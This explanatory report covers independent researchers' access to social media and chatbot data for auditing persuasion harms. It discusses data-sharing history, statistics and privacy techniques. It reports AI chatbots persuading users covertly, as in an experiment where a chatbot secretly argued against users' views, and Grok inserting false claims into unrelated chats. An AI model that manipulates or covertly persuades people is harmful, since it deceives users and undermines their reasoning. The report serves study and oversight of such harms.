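# Independent Researcher Access to Platform and AI Model Data for Auditing Persuasion Harms

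## What an outside auditor of persuasion needs to know

Social media platforms and AI chatbots influence what people believe, buy and vote for, and the companies that run them hold most of the records of that influence. An outside auditor is anyone who studies this influence without working for the company, such as a university researcher, a regulator or a journalist. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for the Virginia legislature, describes an information asymmetry in which companies guard their data, test reports and products, so governments and independent researchers have to gather evidence slowly and often indirectly. The report cites missing data as one reason social media policy came late.

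Take one question an auditor might ask: did a chatbot shift votes in the US midterm elections of November 2026? People certainly consulted chatbots about their ballots. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through the races with ChatGPT, the chatbot of the company OpenAI. On Election Day about 10% of US conversations with Claude, a rival chatbot, touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). OpenAI undertakes, in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, to monitor its models for bias and keep ChatGPT politically neutral. Someone could accept all of this and still not know whether anybody voted differently. For that, an auditor needs five facts:

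1. Who discussed the election with the chatbot, counted in people.
2. What the chatbot told them.
3. How the system arrived at those answers, including any hidden instructions and anything it had stored about the user.
4. How the same people would have voted without the conversation.
5. Whether any change of mind lasted until they voted.

These facts trace persuasion from exposure to effect, and outsiders rarely have all of them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came close by building their own chatbot service and recruiting 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. Only 60% of that group ever had a conversation that mentioned the subject. Attitudes across the whole group moved by 0.034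 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of answers between people), while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. Anyone who knew only the second figure would have badly overestimated the covert campaign's effect. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argue more generally that people must first receive a message and then accept it, and found that reaching people at scale was the harder part for chatbots.

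### Persuasion harm, legitimate persuasion and false content

Persuasion harm is the damage a system does when it changes people's beliefs, choices or behaviour through deception, manipulation or influence at scale. Most persuasion does no such damage. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) treats persuasion as a legitimate and central part of democratic debate that becomes risky under particular conditions, such as foreign interference or the manipulation of vulnerable people.

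Rational persuasion and manipulation are usually distinguished by method. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion as persuasion through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. In the paper's example, a fitness coach may cite good health research and shame the client's body in the same session.

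*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation causes process harm when it undermines someone's reasoning, even if it fails to change their mind, while outcome harm requires a change that leaves the person worse off. In experiments with 10,101 participants, the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success in changing beliefs or behaviour. An auditor who counts manipulative sentences in transcripts is therefore measuring process harm and needs other data to measure outcome harm. The distinction matters legally because Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

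The definition should include influence at scale because some campaigns would contain no objectionable sentence. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were crude, and people noticed them. A company could instead instruct its chatbot to favour one side of a policy debate using only accurate arguments. Millions of users would then get true statements that a single company had selected without telling them.

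The amount of false content on a service is a poor measure of harm. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) reports a study of more than 13,000 Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive to the people who saw them, but few people saw them. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubt had 46 times the impact of the flagged ones. One of the most viewed, a true newspaper story about a doctor who died shortly after vaccination, drew tens of millions of views.

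### The records and who holds them

Researchers divide the evidence into public data, which any user of a service could see, and non-public data, which only the company holds.

| Record | What it contains | Who holds it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public content | Posts, comments, view totals | The company, and anyone who collects it | What people could have seen |
| Exposure logs | Which items appeared on whose screen, and when | The company | Who saw what |
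| Ranking and targeting data | Scores that order a feed, inferred interests, advertisers' chosen audiences | The company; advertisers know their own settings | Why this person saw this item |
| Company experiments | Results from random groups of users who got different versions of a service | The company | What would have happened otherwise |
| Conversation logs | Both sides of each chat | The company; users can see their own | What the chatbot told each person |
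| Model versions | The exact model in service on a given date | The developer | Whether a test today applies to last month's conversations |
| System prompts | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message | The developer, or the business that deploys the model | Whether someone told the model to take a side |
| Training objectives | What the training process rewarded, such as accuracy or user approval | The developer | Why the model tends to answer as it does |

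Public content is the easiest of these for auditors to get, but it is also the easiest to read too much into. A view total doesn't show how many people saw something, so a million views may come from a million people or from far fewer who came back repeatedly. Auditors can tell the difference with exposure data, which records what each user was actually shown or told.

Outsiders also have trouble requesting records when they can only guess that the records exist. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote in which the information scientist Katrin Weller said that researchers who want non-public data must first imagine what a platform does internally, from profiling users to flagging problematic content. Records of company experiments are especially valuable. Platforms constantly test changes on random groups of users, so a company may already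 have the comparison that an outside researcher would need years to arrange.

Because the ballot is secret, company logs don't show how people voted, and an auditor has to rely on surveys or on results for whole districts. Attitudes are a doubtful substitute for votes, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

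### Auditing a feed and auditing a chatbot

A feed selects from items that already exist. Thousands of people see a post with the same wording, and an auditor can save a copy and test it on volunteers a year later. But the auditor doesn't know who saw the post or why the ranking system showed it to them.

A chatbot writes for one reader, and each reply depends on what that reader has typed. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes every conversation as a unique trajectory and criticises studies that treat the model as a stable, uniform stimulus. Auditors have no list of most-viewed conversations to start from. Long exchanges are especially hard to audit because they let persuasion proceed in steps too small to notice, as El-Sayed and colleagues warn, and because humans review few of them. Political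 talk seems to be concentrated in long exchanges. In all three collections of chats examined in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the political share rose with the length of the conversation, so an auditor who sends a chatbot single questions will miss much of it.

A chatbot is easier to audit than a feed in two respects. Its logs record what users wrote, sometimes including their initial opinion, which a feed's exposure log does not. Covert persuasion also has to appear in the text, so outsiders who keep sending the same prompts could detect a change in the answers, as Velez and colleagues point out. Such a test shows what the chatbot is liable to write, but not how many users received it, and it may not apply to the period in question if the developer has since replaced the model.

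### From exposure to a population effect

A rough estimate of the total effect multiplies three terms:

people changed = number exposed × average effect × share that persists

Suppose a conversation with a chatbot raises the chance that someone votes yes on a ballot measure by 2 percentage points, and that 40% of this effect lasts until polling day. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on attitudes remained after a month. If 1 million voters had such a conversation, the measure would gain 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 8,000 votes. If 20 million did, it would gain 160,000. To choose between these totals, an auditor needs to know how many voters had the conversation, which more precise laboratory measurements of its effect can't show.

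Published figures on exposure do not fill the gap, because surveys count people while company data count conversations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election, and a poll in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15% of registered US voters planned to seek political information from them. Politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, according to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of totals that Anthropic released. These numbers need not conflict. If the average user holds 100 conversations over a campaign, half a percent comes to one political conversation for every two users, which could mean one each for half of all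 users or fifty each for one user in a hundred. The published share would be the same in both cases, although the second exposes a fiftieth as many people.

The effect size also has to match the definition of exposure. The 0.034 that Velez and colleagues measured is an average over everyone in the covert group, including the 40% whom the message never reached. Their estimate for people who got a persuasive conversation because of the experiment is 0.068, and the 0.36 applies to a full, open argument. Multiplying 0.36 by the number of people who use a chatbot would inflate the total about tenfold.

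Exposure data allowed the Facebook vaccine study to combine the estimated effect of each link with the size of its audience. The study estimated that unflagged sceptical content lowered intention to get vaccinated by 2.3 percentage points. Across the roughly 233 million US users reported in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025), that is about 5.4 million lost intentions. Allen's own rough estimate of lost vaccinations is lower, at about 3 million people, and not everyone who intends to get vaccinated does so.

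### How many people a test needs

The second term, the average effect, usually comes from an experiment, and small effects demand very large ones. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 16 / d²

where d is the standardised effect: the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there.

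For an effect of 0.36, the formula gives about 125 people per group, which a university can recruit in an afternoon. For an effect of 0.02, it gives 16 / 0.0004 = 40,000 per group. Effects that small can decide a close election. When voters split evenly, a yes-or-no vote has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a shift of one percentage point is an effect of 0.02. Velez and colleagues had this problem when they recoded participants' answers as votes in an imaginary referendum. Covert persuasion moved the result by an estimated 1 point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the data are consistent with no effect and with a swing that would decide many contests. Researchers need fewer people if they measure each person's attitude beforehand, but detecting an effect this small is still expensive.

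Auditors need even larger samples when only some people in a group see the persuasive content. If only a tenth of them see it, the average effect across the group falls to a tenth and the required sample grows a hundredfold. A large platform can assign that many users to an experiment, whereas a university would have to recruit them and often pay them. This is a large part of why researchers seek a company's cooperation even when they would rather work without it.

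### Four criteria and the available routes

Four criteria serve to judge any route by which outsiders might reach this evidence.

- Coverage of exposure: how much of what people actually saw or read the route captures, and for which people. Data on volunteers or on public posts may be detailed and still omit those most affected.
- Ability to show cause: whether the route allows a credible comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Random assignment is the strongest basis. A log on its own rarely suffices, because people who ask a chatbot about politics differ from people who do not.
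- Independence from the company: who chooses the question, who controls the data and who can delay or veto publication.
- Protection of users: whether the people in the data stay safe from identification and misuse. Political conversations can reveal beliefs that someone has told nobody else.

The criteria conflict with one another. When Anthropic let three outside groups study its usage data in 2026, the researchers received only aggregated categories, not the conversations. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* acknowledges that a poorly worded question could produce misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because no one could read the conversations.

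Some companies voluntarily release data, either as files or through a research API, which lets researchers query a service with their own programs. Others have run experiments with academics, in which the company changes what users see and the academics help design and analyse the study. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to public data from the largest platforms and search engines. It also lets researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain specified non-public data if they study systemic risks, a legal category that includes harm to elections. Britain and the United States have taken their own approaches to access. AI developers analyse their own conversation logs and publish the totals, and outsiders occasionally choose the questions. Researchers can also test a model without any of the developer's data, or ask users to donate their own feeds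 and chat histories. Bruns reports that Weller advises combining these sources, because the legal right of access provides only part of what researchers need.

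## Data that companies chose to share, and later withdrew

For most of the past two decades, outsiders studied social media with whatever data the companies agreed to share, and the companies decided who received it and for how long. From about 2010, many platforms gave outside programs free access through application programming interfaces (APIs). Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues explain in *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) that companies built these APIs mainly for commercial partners, such as businesses that wanted to automate their video uploads, and that research was an incidental benefit.

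### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 the public learned that an academic, working as an app developer, had collected data on Facebook users and sold it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The sale broke the academic's agreement with Facebook. Facebook responded by restricting its interface, the Graph API. According to Mimizuka and colleagues, researchers then had no way to collect Facebook data systematically without violating the company's terms.

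The scandal also made Facebook more willing to negotiate with academics. Gary King, a Harvard political scientist, had met Facebook executives that month to ask for more data and left without a commitment. The story broke a few days later, and Facebook soon called him, according to Financial Advisor's *If You're a Facebook User, You're a Research Subject*. Some researchers doubted the company's motives. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) quotes the view that Facebook wanted to "gain positive news coverage and to reduce political pressure on the company".

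### How Social Science One worked

King and Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, published their plan in April 2018 and founded an organisation, Social Science One, to run it. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) explains that consultants who sign a nondisclosure agreement can see a company's data but usually need its permission to publish, while outside academics can publish freely but can't see the data. No company would give one person both access and freedom to publish, so King and Persily gave each to a different group.

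Senior academics formed a commission. Its core members signed confidentiality agreements, could question Facebook about any relevant system or policy, and gave up the right to publish what they learned without the company's approval. Other researchers applied for particular datasets and kept their freedom to publish. The process had five steps:

1. Facebook and Social Science One agreed on a general topic, beginning with elections and democracy.
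2. The commission found out what data existed and which questions they could answer.
3. It announced an open competition, and peer reviewers and ethicists assessed the proposals.
4. The commission chose the winners. Facebook and the funders had no vote.
5. The winners analysed the data and published without showing Facebook their findings for approval.

The second step would have spared researchers from guessing which records a company keeps. Charitable foundations funded the research, seven at the launch and eight by 2019, with politics as different as those of the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network. They pooled their grants and a non-profit research body, the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), distributed them, so no study depended on a single donor or on Facebook for funding.

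Facebook still kept a good deal of control. It helped the foundations pick the two co-chairs, and it could stop a project that threatened users' privacy, its trade secrets, its legal obligations or its position in a lawsuit. Facebook also described the research as "entirely prospective", meaning it would concern upcoming elections, although much of the public anger was about 2016. Under the grant conditions in SSRC (2020), researchers could run only the analyses they had proposed and had to apply again for new ones, and Social Science One and Facebook monitored their work. If Facebook broke its promises, the commission had to announce it publicly, but it could not compel the company to keep them. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, considered the model reasonable for highly sensitive data on individuals but perhaps unsuitable for other kinds.

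### The delays and the funders' deadline

In July 2018, Axios reported that Facebook had handed over about a petabyte of data (*Facebook gives researchers massive data set to study misinformation*, 2018). But researchers did not receive the full dataset until February 2020. The work took twenty months instead of the two that King and Persily had expected.

Facebook's main reason was privacy law, specifically the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its own consent decree with the US Federal Trade Commission. At times it argued that these barred researchers from analysing data on individuals even after names were removed. King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, disagreed with that reading of the law, but conceded that Facebook had paid a $5 billion fine after Cambridge Analytica and would be the one to pay again if they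 were wrong. Facebook also lacked the systems to share data on this scale, and dozens of employees had to build them.

In August 2019, the foundations funding the project recommended winding it down unless Facebook delivered the promised data by 30 September. In a letter quoted in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019), they wrote that 83 scholars had access to only part of that data and that some could not complete the research they had been funded to do. In mid-September, Facebook released an interim file of about 32 million web links. The file showed how often people had shared each link publicly but not how many had seen it, so it was of little use for studying exposure.

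The original funders withdrew. They disagreed about what had gone wrong, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says*. One donor, Arnold, looked back with "at least some degree of cynicism", while Jesse Blumenthal of the Charles Koch Institute thought everyone had acted in good faith.

In December 2019 the project's European advisers, joined by King and Persily, called the situation "untenable" in a statement published by Social Science One. They pointed out that Facebook already reviewed and approved businesses that used its APIs and could do the same for scientists. They asked the platforms to publish legal analyses of any law that the platforms said prevented sharing. They also wanted independent auditors to verify the data, because every finding otherwise depended on trusting the company to supply complete and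 accurate records.

### The link data and the missing half of US users

The dataset released in February 2020 covered 38 million links that people had publicly shared more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. It held over 10 trillion numbers. For each link, Facebook provided views, clicks, shares and reactions, grouped by age, gender, country and month, along with fact-checkers' ratings and users' reports of false news and hate speech (Facebook, 2020). For the United States, it also grouped people by the political pages they followed (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set*, 2020). Facebook added random noise to the figures to protect people's privacy.

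The data on views mattered most for research on persuasion. King and Persily wrote that no internet company had ever given academics such exposure data. By August 2020, more than 100 scholars in seventeen teams had approval to use the dataset, which covered 46 countries, according to Social Science One's *New Data, New Datasets, New Research Projects* (2020).

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data it had shared with researchers left out about half of its US users, those whose activity revealed no political leaning. This was a serious gap for anyone studying persuasion, since people without firm politics may be among the easiest to persuade.

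Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the error. In August 2021 Facebook published its first Widely Viewed Content Report, a quarterly account of the most-seen content on the service. Smith (2021) recounts in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* that Giglietto compared the report with the research data and the two did not match. Giglietto had also been one of the advisers who asked for independent verification in 2019. Under King and Persily's design, the commission was responsible for certifying the data, yet the error lasted about nineteen months after the full release. An outsider caught it only because Facebook happened to publish a second set of figures.

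Researchers told reporters that they had lost months of work and that doctorates were at risk. One feared that Facebook had undermined the research deliberately. The only published reanalysis among these accounts makes sabotage look less likely. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) recalculated the share of clicks on Facebook that went to fake news in December 2018. Their estimate fell from 10% with the faulty data to 7% with the corrected data, so the error had made Facebook look worse. Their main conclusion held, but the reanalysis covers only one study, so we can't tell from it how the error affected the others.

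That conclusion concerned a different flaw. To protect privacy, Facebook had deliberately omitted links with fewer than 100 public shares from the dataset. Among the links that people view, false stories are more likely than others to be shared publicly, so a larger share of them pass the threshold. For example, if 25 of every 1,000 clicks go to fake news, and 60% of those clicks but only 20% of the others go to links that pass, the dataset records 15 clicks on fake news and 195 on everything else. Fake news then appears to make up 7% of clicks, when its real share is 2.5%. Allen, Mobius and colleagues found a gap of this size when they compared the corrected data with a representative panel run by the research company Nielsen.

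### Twitter's academic API

Twitter's academic API gave researchers free access to about 10 million tweets a month and let them search the whole archive back to 2006. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) found that the API returned very good samples, but that older tweets gradually became unavailable, so a study that started late could miss part of the record.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022 and later renamed it X. In February 2023 the company told researchers free academic access would end. The new prices included $5,000 a month for one million tweets, and at that rate the old academic allowance would have cost $50,000 a month. Large customers paid $42,000 to $210,000 a month. According to a researchers' letter published by Nieman Lab, the most expensive plan supplied 80% fewer tweets than a sample Twitter had previously sold to academics, at about 400 times the price.

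Some projects stopped midway. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) relied on a data field that identified which tweets were advertisements, but lost that field and its free access during data collection. In a September 2023 survey of 167 researchers, which Dang reported for Reuters, respondents listed 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. The survey reached people through research networks and email lists, and researchers who had lost a project had more reason to answer, so the results don't show what share of all Twitter research was affected.

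*RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) counted 33,306 studies using Twitter data that were published between 2006 and 2024. The number of studies grew by a median of 25% a year, then fell by 13% after Twitter began charging for data access. The 13% fall probably understates the eventual loss, because much of the 2024 research used data collected before the change. Price may not explain the whole drop. One information scientist told Mimizuka and colleagues that studying X had become ethically wrong because it supported Musk's business.

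Money seems to have motivated the change. A former employee told Reuters that the company urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs. Posts had also become valuable as training data for AI language models, which gave platforms another reason to stop sharing them for free. In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical reports, and accused it of improperly accessing data. In the Reuters survey, 104 of the 167 researchers worried about legal action over their findings or their use of data. Scraping, or collecting posts directly from the website, was therefore a risky substitute for the API. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) reports that Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who kept their existing datasets.

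### CrowdTangle

Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded CrowdTangle in 2011. Facebook bought it in 2016 and made it free. CrowdTangle showed how many likes, comments and shares public posts on Facebook and Instagram received, and people could use it without programming. Facebook promoted the tool, and in 2020 it gave access to election boards in every US state so they could spot misinformation and voter suppression.

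That year Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, used CrowdTangle to run an automated Twitter account listing the ten link posts from US pages that drew the most engagement each day. Giglietto helped set it up. Right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro regularly dominated the list, which embarrassed Facebook's executives. One of them, Hegeman, objected that engagement was the wrong measure and that reach, the number of feeds in which a story appeared, would show far more mainstream news. The two measures can easily differ, because a post can draw many comments from a small audience. But Hegeman could not share the reach figures, according to *What content is popular on Facebook?* (Zuckerman, 2021). Facebook later published some of them in the Widely Viewed Content Report, the report Giglietto used to catch the error in the link data.

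Meta, formerly Facebook, closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. More than 170 people and organisations, including Silverman, had signed a letter asking it to wait until January 2025. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called CrowdTangle a "degrading tool" that could not measure reach, according to CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle*. Meta also presented the closure as part of its effort to comply with the DSA's data-access rules. The European Commission saw no "adequate replacement" for the tool and had already opened formal proceedings against Meta that April.

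Clegg was right that engagement is different from reach, and an auditor who treats engagement as exposure will make mistakes. That is a reason to build a better tool, but it doesn't explain why Meta couldn't keep the old one running alongside it through an election.

There is less evidence on the effects of CrowdTangle's closure than for Twitter, and it comes mostly from individual projects. Giglietto's team had used CrowdTangle to detect groups of accounts sharing the same links in a coordinated way, and sent the results to fact-checkers three times a day. Meta's new tool did not permit the automatic export this required.

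### The Meta Content Library

The replacement, the Meta Content Library, began as a trial in 2023. Researchers can search it through a website or an API. It improved on CrowdTangle in some ways and was worse in others:

| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Journalists, researchers, election officials | Researchers at academic and non-profit institutions |
| View totals for public posts | No | Yes |
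| Text of comments | No | Yes |
| Tracking a post's performance over time | Yes | Not in 2024 |
| Automatic export of results | Yes | Not in 2024 |

A non-profit outside a university can qualify only if scientific or public interest research is a main purpose or core activity, which excludes most newsrooms. In 2024 the library covered personal Facebook profiles only if Meta had verified them or they had at least 25,000 followers (The Washington Times, 2024). Researchers in small countries complained to Mimizuka and colleagues that such thresholds suit the United States, where major politicians have many more followers than those in their own countries.

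Researchers must use the API in a secure environment, such as the virtual enclave at SOMAR, the University of Michigan's social media archive. According to SOMAR, researchers in the enclave have no internet access and cannot move files in or out or take screenshots. Since March 2026, new teams have paid a $1,000 setup fee and $371 a month, or $5,452 for the first year. ICPSR, the university's data consortium, used to review applications independently, but since December 2025 Meta has managed them through its own system (SOMAR, 2026), so researchers now apply to the company they want to study.

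Researchers' early experience with the library was poor. Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed researchers, 19 of whom had applied for access. Six had been accepted, one had been refused, and most of the others were still waiting. One European researcher with access called the API "barely usable" and blamed a design focused too heavily on preventing leaks. Clegg had described the library as "a very good-faith effort", according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024). Privacy is a weak justification for the tightest of these controls, because the posts are already public and CrowdTangle had offered many of them with far fewer restrictions. The data are also incomplete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports retrieving only about half of the posts that Instagram's Explore feed had shown to test accounts.

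### What the shared data showed about persuasion

The Facebook vaccine study is probably the best evidence about persuasion to come from data that companies shared voluntarily. It took its audience figures from the Social Science One link data. The study could not have compared flagged and unflagged stories using CrowdTangle's counts of likes and comments.

The link data described groups, not individuals, so they could not show whether the people who saw a story later changed their minds. A researcher could look up how often women in a certain age band had viewed a link in a given month, but could not find out how any of those women answered a survey or whether they voted. King and Persily had begun planning a remedy with Facebook, in which respondents to academic surveys would let researchers combine their answers with their Facebook activity. The released data covered only web links, and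 so left out photos, uploaded videos and plain text posts. They also included no comparison between randomly assigned groups, although the original design had allowed for experiments.

Even trends were hard to interpret. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* examined the link data for 46 countries from 2017 to 2021 and found that sharing rose and fell almost identically in countries with very different politics. Drawing partly on leaked company documents, the paper attributes this to changes in how Facebook ranked posts, which altered the number of links that reached 100 public shares. An apparent surge at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic was largely the end of a rise that had begun in mid-2019. A researcher who didn't know about the ranking changes could easily have mistaken their effects for a change in what people cared about.

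Twitter's API and CrowdTangle were better suited to studying people who try to persuade others than to studying their audiences. Researchers could see how a propaganda campaign spread, which accounts took part and which messages drew a response. They had no comparable record of the people who read a post without responding, who may be most of its audience.

Voluntary access may also affect which questions researchers ask. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 social media papers in leading journals and found that 49% had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, employment or joint work. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in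 research on platform dynamics. The study can't show that the companies caused this pattern, because researchers who already prefer to study users may be more likely to work with companies. But companies sometimes rule out questions directly. In a collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a research non-profit, four selected labs will receive data about teenage users but may not request the specific content those teenagers saw, engaged with or shared.

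## Methods that protect users while researchers analyse their data

Facebook blamed privacy law for most of the delay in releasing its link data. The privacy concern was reasonable, even where it also suited Facebook, because records of what people watch, read and ask can reveal their illnesses, debts and politics. Statisticians and engineers have developed several ways to analyse such records while protecting the people in them, but each makes some audit questions harder to answer.

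### Why removing names is not enough

In 2006 the internet company AOL published a large set of search queries, replacing each username with a number that still linked that person's queries. Academic researchers had been asking for such data, according to *The Curse of Dimensionality*, an article from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90 of unique queries* describes one user who had searched for numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, a surname and a named housing development. No single query identified her, but journalists were able to find her from the sequence.

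Removing names from viewing records does not always protect users. Netflix released film ratings without names, and researchers identified some of the people by matching the dates of their ratings with public reviews on IMDb, as Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* explains.

An attacker can identify someone's record from a few unrelated facts. Suppose a country has 50 million people, and the attacker knows three such facts about someone, each true of one person in 1,000. On average, only 0.05 people would match all three by chance, so a matching record almost certainly belongs to the person the attacker has in mind. A month of browsing contains hundreds of facts like these.

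An older method, k-anonymity, requires every record to share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. A company achieves this by making details vaguer (a region instead of a postcode) or by deleting unusual records. This works for a table with age, sex and region, but hardly any two people have the same full browsing history, so the company would have to blur or delete nearly everything. K-anonymity also doesn't help if everyone in a group has the same secret. If 50 indistinguishable users all searched for the same rare disease, anyone who can place a neighbour in that group learns that the neighbour searched for it.

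### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects users by adding random noise to published statistics about them. The company keeps the raw logs, counts what it wants to publish, and alters each count by a random amount. Researchers see only the altered counts.

The formal guarantee compares two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular person's data and the other does not. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

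Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including someone can make a result at most 65% more likely. Delta (δ) is a small amount by which the probability can exceed that limit, often one in 100,000. Lowering either value strengthens privacy but requires more noise.

The Gaussian mechanism draws the noise from a bell curve centred on zero. For ε below 1, a standard formula sets the curve's standard deviation at

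σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Here Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one person can change the published numbers. If each person can add one view to one count, Δ is 1, and with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 the formula gives a σ of about 10. Few researchers would notice noise that small. But a heavy Facebook user may have seen 50,000 different links, adding one to each of 50,000 counts. Because the mechanism measures the combined change as a distance, Δ is then the square root of 50,000, or about 224, which raises σ to nearly 2,200.

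Facebook protects users by adding random noise to the view counts in its link data. The codebook by Messing and colleagues gives the standard deviation of this noise as 2,228. If 1,000 women in one age band and one country saw a link in a given month, the published count has a 95% chance of falling within 1.96 × 2,228 = 4,367 of the truth, or between −3,367 and 5,367. A researcher can't tell this link from one that nobody in the group saw. Deleting the impossible negative counts would push the average up, because the positive errors would remain.

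Adding counts together reduces the relative error because the errors partly cancel. Across 10,000 such links, the true total is 10 million views, while the noise has a standard deviation of 2,228 × √10,000 = 222,800, or about 2% of the total. Researchers can therefore use the link data to estimate how often older women viewed a broad class of stories, but not how often they viewed one obscure story.

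The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, which is its main advantage over k-anonymity. It doesn't hide facts about groups. It also weakens with each further release from the same logs, because each one reveals a little more, so the company has to account for their combined effect on privacy. FPF notes that this limits how many new datasets a company can publish.

### What the noise does to a regression

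Noise also distorts relationships between variables. Suppose a researcher has, for many demographic groups, the number of views of vaccine-sceptical links and the percentage of people who later got vaccinated, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line is the covariance of views and vaccination divided by the variance of views. Independent noise leaves the covariance unchanged on average but adds its own variance to the denominator, so

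slope found = true slope × Var(x) / (Var(x) + noise variance)

where Var(x) is the variance of the true view counts. If the true counts have a standard deviation of 1,000, their variance is 1,000,000. The noise variance is 2,228², or about 4,964,000. The fraction comes to 0.17, and a real fall of 3 percentage points in vaccination for every 1,000 views would look like a fall of half a point. With one noisy predictor the error always runs towards zero, so a careless analysis makes a platform look less harmful than it is.

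Georgina Evans and Gary King, the co-founder of Social Science One, worked out a correction in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (2023). It depends on Facebook having published the size of the noise. For a single predictor, the researcher subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the published counts:

corrected slope = Cov(published x, y) / (Var(published x) − noise variance)

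In the example, the subtraction brings the denominator from 5,964,000 back to 1,000,000 and the slope back to 3 points. With several noisy predictors, uncorrected errors can also enlarge a slope or reverse its sign. The method makes the equivalent subtraction for all the predictors together.

The correction removes the bias but doesn't recover the information lost to the noise. For a small effect, the standard error in this example is about 2.4 times what exact counts would have given, so the researcher needs roughly six times as many groups to reach the same precision. The noise matters less when the true counts vary much more than the noise does. If their standard deviation is 10,000, the uncorrected slope is only 5% too small.

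Facebook omitted links with fewer than 100 public shares. Researchers can correct for noise of a known size, but they can't reconstruct the omitted links from the ones that remain.

### Secure environments

A secure environment leaves the data accurate but restricts what researchers can do with it. The host loads individual records, without names, onto computers it controls. Approved researchers can log in to view and analyse the records, but can't copy anything out. A reviewer checks any table or chart they want to publish before releasing it.

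The reviewer checks for results that reveal information about individuals, either alone or in combination. For example, a researcher might export a table showing that 40 of the 200 people who saw an advertisement changed their voting intention. If a later table leaves out one person and shows 39 of 199, anyone who compares the two can work out that the omitted person changed their voting intention. The reviewer therefore has to compare new results with earlier exports, and usually rejects figures based on very few people.

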